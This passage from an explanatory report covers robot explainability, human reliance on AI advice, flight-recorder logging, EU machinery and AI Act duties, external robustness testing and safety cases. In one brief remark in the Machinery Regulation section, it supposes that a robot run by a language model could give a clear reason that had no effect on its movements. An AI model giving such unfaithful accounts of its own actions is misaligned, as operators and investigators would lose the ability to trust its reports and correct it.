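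The paper also describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when a biased AI model gave them advice with explanations. The explanations did not help them notice the bias or prevent the drop in accuracy, but they may not have caused it, since biased advice can lower accuracy without any explanation.

Longer explanations don't seem to lead people to trust the right amount. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people judged answers from a language model. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The conversational explanations in the drone security experiment had much the same effect.

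But people don't always treat explanations as a sign of competence. Ambsdorf and colleagues found no such effect on ratings or bets. An explanation's content can also matter. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations helped when they revealed where and why the AI might fail. In the paper's own experiment, people answered questions with AI teammates. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question, which people could check, increased appropriate switching between the human's and the AI's answers by 12%. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), written explanations barely changed people's reliance on the system, but reliance improved when people were shown how certain the system was.

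This suggests that a robot needs to word its explanation differently when it is likely to be wrong. If it says only "No vehicles detected", the worker can't tell whether the lens is clean or covered in mud. Adding "but the rear camera is half blocked" gives the worker a reason to look round.

The objection about competence in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* might apply even to a faithful report from a safety controller's log, because it concerns how people respond to being given any reason. Good explanations of a robot's halts could lead a crew to trust the whole robot, including the parts that no proof covers.

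The paper proposes instead that experts verify and certify systems, so that users can rely on them much as patients rely on doctors. This could make robots safer, but if people respond to robots as they did to the financial adviser, certification alone will not match their trust to what the robot can do. The paper also recommends making users stop and ask why a recommendation might be wrong, which is closer to what has worked in experiments.

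### Explaining when trust is too low

Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether an assistant should adjust its explanations to the user's trust. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. Each person gave an answer, saw the assistant's answer and stated confidence, and then could change their own. They learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10 before the next question.

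When trust was below 5, the assistant added three or four sentences in support of its answer. When trust was above 8, it gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. A language model had written the supporting text to fit whichever answer the assistant gave, so the text was meant to sound plausible even when the answer was wrong.

Giving people supporting explanations only when their trust was low reduced under-reliance at those moments by 13% to 31% and improved the accuracy of their final decisions by 10% to 19%. Giving them reasons for doubt when their trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Supporting explanations on every question helped less, and doctors were less accurate with them than with no explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who are always given explanations see so many misleading ones that they stop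 trusting explanations. When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced over-reliance, even without an explanation.

The supporting text defended wrong answers as well as right ones, so its accuracy can't explain why it helped. It may have helped because people who were about to dismiss the assistant took a second look. That explanation would fit the result for the ten-second wait, though the experiment doesn't settle the question.

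The method has two weaknesses for a robot. First, it depends on knowing how much the user trusts the machine. A foreman will not rate his trust after every trip, so the robot would have to estimate it from his behaviour, and the best attempt at this had a correlation of only 0.51 with what people reported. Second, the method treats high trust as a problem in itself. The assistant was right 64% to 71% of the time, so a trust rating of 9 was probably too generous, but the same rating might suit a safety filter that has never failed under the conditions its proof assumes. The beam robot could instead adjust its explanations to its own reliability, for example by warning everybody on site when rain starts to affect the scanner. It would not need to estimate anyone's trust to do this, but nobody seems to have tested the approach.

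### From the screen to the building site

The strongest evidence that explanations can improve reliance comes from Srinivasan and Thomason's work and the other studies of text-based assistants, and it may not carry over to moving machines. Participants in those studies had time to think, and had to wait 15 seconds before making a final decision when supporting text appeared, whereas the worker in the braking example has two seconds. Participants also learned straight away whether the assistant had been right, but a worker who refuses to cross behind the robot may never find out whether it was safe. Finally, participants made a deliberate choice each time, while somebody who walks past the beam robot every morning relies on it without making a decision.

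The findings are more likely to apply to decisions people make while the robot is standing still, such as whether to reset it after a halt or let it work beside a new crew. A ten-second wait would do no harm then, nor would a short list of reasons why restarting might be a mistake.

To study how people make decisions around moving robots, researchers need to expose them to a robot that is sometimes dangerously wrong, which would be unethical on a real site. Simulators avoid this problem, as in the racing study. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes a system for simulating evacuations with robots, built because realistic physical evacuations are so hard to stage. Researchers could similarly simulate the building site, show people the green light while a dumper approaches, with and without an explanation, and count how many step out.

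## What must a robot record and explain, and to whom?

A robot can give the true reason for an action only if it still has a record of that reason. Engineers therefore have to decide, before they build the robot, what it will store. From January 2027, European law will specify some of what robots must store.

### A rover that stores its reasons

Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell plan a whole robot around its explanations in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, which they wrote in 2022 and posted online in 2026.

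In their design, a belief-desire-intention agent makes the high-level decisions, such as where to go next. This is the kind of program Fisher calls a rational agent. Its beliefs are what it takes to be true of itself and its surroundings, its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. Engineers write its plans in advance and specify the events that trigger them. The agent turns processed sensor readings into beliefs, such as "there is an obstacle ahead", and follows one plan until new information triggers another. Neural networks may still do narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in images.

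A component called the Explainer sits beside the agent and stores the sensor data, the beliefs the agent drew from them, which plan was triggered and why. (Xu and colleagues' decision trace stores similar facts about a safety controller.) To keep this record complete, all the robot's information passes through the agent and the Explainer. Other components may exchange data directly only if they send the same data to the agent and the Explainer at the same time.

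Their example is a wheeled rover that patrols a store where steel drums hold low-level radioactive waste. It measures radiation at a series of waypoints, keeps a set distance from the drums and avoids areas of high radiation if it can. On its way from waypoint A to waypoint B, the rover detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. When the operator asks, "Why did you go to C instead of B?", the Explainer looks up the belief that made the agent give up its plan. It answers that the sensors indicate an obstacle between A and B and that the rover must not collide with obstacles. It could add a picture of the supposed obstacle for the operator to check. This answer explains why the rover gave up on B but not why it chose C over another waypoint, D. The Explainer also stores which plan the obstacle triggered, and it would have to include this to explain the choice of C.

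A nuclear inspector might ask, "Why can't you go to waypoint X?" The rover has never tried to go there, so the store holds no answer. The Explainer sends the agent the instruction "go to X" as a dry run. The agent finds the matching plan and checks it against its current beliefs, but cannot select it. The Explainer reports that the plan is blocked because the rover's map places X closer to a drum than the rules allow. Engineers would probably have to modify an existing agent to support dry runs and ensure that a trial instruction never moves the rover. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest asking such questions in a simulation before anyone connects the agent to a real robot.

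A dry run tests one instruction against one set of beliefs, while a model checker covers every execution of the agent's program. A model checker already exists for the agent language Gwendolen. It checks the code that will run on the robot, which removes one possible mismatch between model and machine. But the properties it proves are about the agent's decisions and beliefs. One of the paper's examples is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal, and a rover might believe this wrongly while its wheels are spinning in place.

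Likewise, a proof that the agent never chooses a waypoint too close to a drum on its map does not cover a drum that somebody has since moved. The rover's answer to the inspector at least mentions the map, so the inspector can check it.

Luckcuck and colleagues did not implement the design, so nobody knows how well it would work or how much it would slow a robot down. Like Fisher's approach, it can't explain a robot's behaviour when one network controls the wheels directly.

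### A separate explainer for each part

Engineers can also add explanations to an existing robot. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) did this with a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, used as a home assistant. The robot was given five explainers, one each for planning, navigation, speech, asking people for help and recommending pizzas. The speech explainer fills in a template, while the help-request explainer uses a model of cause and effect to work out what would have changed the outcome.

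A selector decides which explainer answers a question. If the robot's last plan was invalid or one of its steps failed, the selector picks the explainer for the part at fault. Otherwise, a language model chooses an explainer based on the wording of the question. A person can therefore ask "Why didn't you bring it?" without knowing how the robot is built.

The researchers staged 20 situations, such as a blocked route or a person who refuses to help. Each task had three versions, with three questions about each, which gave 180 explanations per method. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that read all the logs, and with a version of HEXAR in which all five explainers answered and a language model merged the results.

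| | HEXAR | One language model | All explainers, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the true cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Included something false | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Named the cause and nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 1.7 seconds | 7.9 seconds | 10.1 seconds |

Consulting more explainers made the answers worse. In one test, the robot could not move because it was plugged into its charger. HEXAR gave only that reason. The answer merged from several explainers also gave it, but falsely added that the robot's plan had been wrong. Somebody who believed the merged answer might unplug the robot and then waste time rewriting a good plan.

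Three of the researchers marked the explanations without knowing which method had produced each one, and they disagreed on about 1% of the marks. There was no user study. The selector chose the right explainer 179 times out of 180, but each staged situation had one main cause, and a failed step often identified the part at fault. If the beam robot halts for two reasons at once, a selector that picks a single explainer could miss one of them. The alternative, merging several answers, introduced the false statements in this experiment.

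Unlike Luckcuck and colleagues, Love and colleagues have results from a real robot, but their method comes with no proof. They acknowledge that its answers can be only as good as the information the robot makes available.

### A flight recorder for robots

An explainer serves people who can still question the robot. After an accident, the robot may be wrecked, or its maker may have an interest in what it reports. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes a draft standard for a recorder like the ones in aircraft. The recorder stores, with dates and times, what the robot sensed and decided, what it told its motors to do and how they actually moved. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect how the robot behaves.

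Winfield and colleagues note that reading the recorder to answer a live "why did you do that?" would break this one-way rule. Sending a copy of the same data to a separate explainer would avoid the conflict.

The draft is weakest on recording the reasons for a robot's decisions. The field for each decision and its reason is optional, as are the fields for sensor readings and motor commands, so a recorder could meet the draft by storing little more than the time. This flexibility lets one standard fit many robots, but an investigator would need a stricter version. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), an earlier paper that supports the idea, emphasises the robot's internal reasoning. It predicts that a record of the robot's internal states just before an accident will reveal exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. That is plausible for an agent whose internal states are beliefs and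 plans, but less so for a neural network.

The recorder overwrites the oldest data once its memory is full. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data and car recorders as little as 30 seconds. A 30-second record might cover a collision with the beam robot, but it wouldn't show that somebody had loaded the wrong map that morning.

Records that contain only numbers need little storage. Suppose the beam robot writes ten records per second of 1,000 bytes each. That comes to 360 megabytes in a ten-hour shift and 90 gigabytes in a year of 250 shifts, which fits on an ordinary memory card. Adding a 100-kilobyte camera image to each record raises the yearly total to about 9 terabytes. The images might matter most, because they could show whether the robot stopped for a person or for a cloud of dust that it mistook for a worker.

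### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for most machines with powered moving parts. Cars, aircraft and ships have their own rules. Machinery for nuclear installations is exempt if complying could undermine nuclear safety, so the rover might be exempt. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and its new design duties do not apply to the beam robot if its maker places it on the market before then under the old directive.

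Under Annex III of the Regulation, a machine with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that is designed to work with varying levels of autonomy must, where relevant, communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way. The Annex gives the example of "what it is going to do and why". It lists this duty among the principles of ergonomics, alongside leaving enough space for the operator's body to move.

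The duty covers only what the machine plans to do, so it does not clearly require the beam robot to explain yesterday's halt. It also covers only operators, whom the Regulation defines as the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. The foreman who runs the robot is therefore entitled to an explanation, but a bricklayer who works next to it is an "exposed person" and is not entitled to one, even though the robot might hit him.

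The Regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving behaviour". The term surely covers a robot that goes on learning at the building site, and a recital in the European Union's original text describes machines that learn to perform new actions. It less clearly covers a robot whose network finished learning in the factory. The duty also doesn't include a test of whether the reason a robot gives is true. A robot run by a language model could give a clear reason that had no effect on its movements.

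The duty to keep records is more specific. For the same group of machines, software that performs a safety function must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and these data must remain available for one year. A separate log of interventions and new versions of safety software must remain available for five years. A recorder that overwrites its oldest data would meet the one-year rule only if it could store a full year of data.

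Both logs exist only to demonstrate, after a reasoned request from a national authority, that the machine complies with Annex III. This protects workers to some extent, because the duty does not authorise the contractor to use the records to track them. But it does not give the bricklayers access either, so they would need some other legal right to obtain the records of the forty halts and contest their lost pay.

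Other requirements call for evidence that the machine is safe. Its control system must not make it act outside its "defined task and movement space". The limit on movement space is a safety property, which an engineer could write as $G\,\mathit{inside}$ and enforce with a shield. The maker must also assess the risks, including foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended learning. If a self-evolving component uses machine learning to perform a safety function, an outside body has to take part in the assessment. A mathematical proof could be part of the maker's evidence, though the Regulation doesn't require one.

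### How the AI Act reaches robots

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets broader duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, the maker must design such a system so that the deployer, the organisation using it, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system, and they must stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 12 also requires the system to log events automatically.

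The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed these duties because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including some in recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

To avoid overlapping rules, the 2026 amendment removed machinery from the products to which Articles 13 and 14 apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must amend Annex III of the Machinery Regulation to include requirements that reflect these articles, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission publishes them, robot makers cannot know exactly what they will have to explain.

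The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component, which helps decide whether AI in a machine is high-risk. The component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software that only assists users or improves performance does not count. A network that recognises workers and makes the beam robot brake would qualify, but a learned route planner probably would not, unless the whole robot counted as a high-risk AI system. The new duties may therefore cover the robot's stops but not its choice of route, which is often harder to explain.

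In the meantime, the January 2027 requirements apply without official guidance on how to meet them for AI. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, points out in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the Regulation. Harmonised standards are recognised by the EU, and a maker who follows one can presume that the machine meets the matching legal requirements. Until such standards exist, makers may rely on those recognised under the AI Act, if they cover the same requirements.

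### Two voluntary standards

IEEE 7001-2021, the transparency standard discussed earlier in draft form, matches the questions people ask more closely. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each group it covers. For users, level 1 is a manual and level 2 adds interactive training material. At level 3 the robot can briefly explain what it has just done, and at level 4 it can answer questions about what it would do in another situation. At level 5 it explains itself continuously and adapts to what the user needs. A buyer could require level 4 for users and only level 1 for bystanders.

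This covers past actions and people outside the legal definition of an operator, both of which the Machinery Regulation's duty leaves out. But the standard is voluntary, and a level describes what kind of answer the robot can give, not whether users will understand it or act sensibly on it.

ISO 10218:2025 is mainly about physical safety. Its first part is for makers of industrial robots, and its second is for the companies that install them in a workplace. The 2025 edition specifies how reliable safety functions must be and incorporates guidance from ISO/TS 15066, the source of the separation formula given earlier. Inspectors check compliance with methods such as practical tests, measurements and design reviews, and a robot could pass all of these without being able to explain why it acted as it did. The standard covers robot arms, fixed or mounted on a moving base, so a beam carrier without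 an arm would fall outside it.

| Rule | Proof or test evidence | Explanation | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | Risk assessment; the machine stays within its defined task and space | Planned actions and reasons, for operators | Safety decisions for one year and software changes for five, for authorities |
| AI Act duties, due to reach machinery by 2 August 2028 | Accuracy, robustness and risk management | Information for the deployer; output that an overseer can interpret | Automatic event logs |
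| IEEE 7001-2021, voluntary | Information for safety certifiers | Answers for users; simpler information for bystanders | Data for accident investigators |
| ISO 10218:2025, voluntary | Tests and measurements of safety functions | Instructions for use | Design and risk assessment documents |

### Checking a robot from the outside

*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for regulators who want test evidence but have no access to the robot's software. The regulator writes safety rules in STL, watches the robot complete many runs and calculates the robustness of each run, meaning the margin by which the robot kept or broke each rule.

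Three scores summarise the results for a rule. The total robustness value is the sum of the results from all runs. The largest robustness value, despite its name, is the lowest result of any run, so it identifies the worst violation. The average violation robustness value is the mean of the negative results only.

Suppose an inspector watches the beam robot make five trips, during which it must stay at least one metre from workers. Its closest approaches are 1.4, 1.6, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.4 metres, so the margins are 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, −0.1 and −0.6. The total is 0.8, the worst margin is −0.6, and the average margin on the two trips that broke the rule is −0.35. The total is positive even though the robot broke the rule twice, so an inspector should never rely on the total alone.

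Sakano and colleagues tested the method on a learned driver in the video game *Mario Kart* and on a small wheeled robot. They wrote the rules themselves, used the scores to change the controllers' rewards, and retrained the controllers. Compliance with the six rules rose by an average of 43.8%. The totals improved for every rule, but the worst violations became milder for only three. The retrained controllers were tested on the same rules that had guided their training, so the results provide little evidence about rules that nobody wrote down.

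Sakano and colleagues make clear that the method doesn't address rare events. They watched the game driver for 100 runs. A robot that broke a rule on 3% of its trips would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 trips without a violation. At 40 trips a day, it would break the rule more than once a day on average.

They recommend looking for rare but severe failures if the worst violation is much worse than the average one. This comparison would miss the rarest kind of failure, because if only one run in 100 breaks the rule, that run's violation is both the worst and the average. An inspector should look into any severe violation, however few there are.

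ROVER can identify which rule the robot broke and by how much, but not why, because it checks only the robot's behaviour. The maker would have to find the cause using the robot's own records.

### How a safety case joins the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It divides a broad claim into smaller ones and supports each with a proof, a test or other evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how to make robots dependable, likewise combines structured arguments with verification, validation and testing. It also limits every claim to one version of the robot, its tasks and its surroundings.

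For the beam robot, the broad claim might be that it can carry six-metre beams on this site without an unacceptable risk of injury. Part of the case could look like this:

| Claim | Support | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| In the model, the robot always stays one metre from anything ahead | Mathematical proof | An error in the proof |
| The robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared | Braking tests on dry and wet ground | A recorded stop at only 0.7 |
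| The scanner is accurate to 5 centimetres | Tests with objects at known distances | Readings that jump from 1.2 to 6 metres |
| Workers approach no faster than the filter assumes | Observation on the site | A recorded approach at a higher speed |
| One metre ahead is the right rule | Review by riggers and the inspector | A near miss with the rear end of the beam |
| The crew can find out why the robot halted, and does not bypass the filter | Comparison of explanations with the filter's log; a trial with the crew | Repeated overrides |

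The proof supports only one of these claims. The tests and observations support the proof's assumptions, and the records show whether those assumptions remain true during the work. The explanations need separate evidence that they are true and that they help the crew.

Writing the claims side by side can reveal conflicts between parts that each passed their own tests. According to the survey, verified components may fail when combined because their assumptions are incompatible. For example, the filter might rely on a new distance reading every 0.1 seconds, while the scanner sends one only every 0.3 seconds.

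The author also has to defend the claim that halting is safe. According to the survey, halting is often unsafe when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. The beam robot might halt on a slope, or with its beam across the only escape route. There, the safest response might be to move slowly to a clear area before halting, and the case would need separate evidence for that manoeuvre.

A safety case written before the robot starts work can go out of date. According to the survey, evidence from one configuration may not hold after a significant change. If the contractor fits new tyres, somebody has to repeat the braking tests. If the beams change from six metres long to eight, the riggers need to review the rule again, and the heavier load may also change how quickly the robot can stop.
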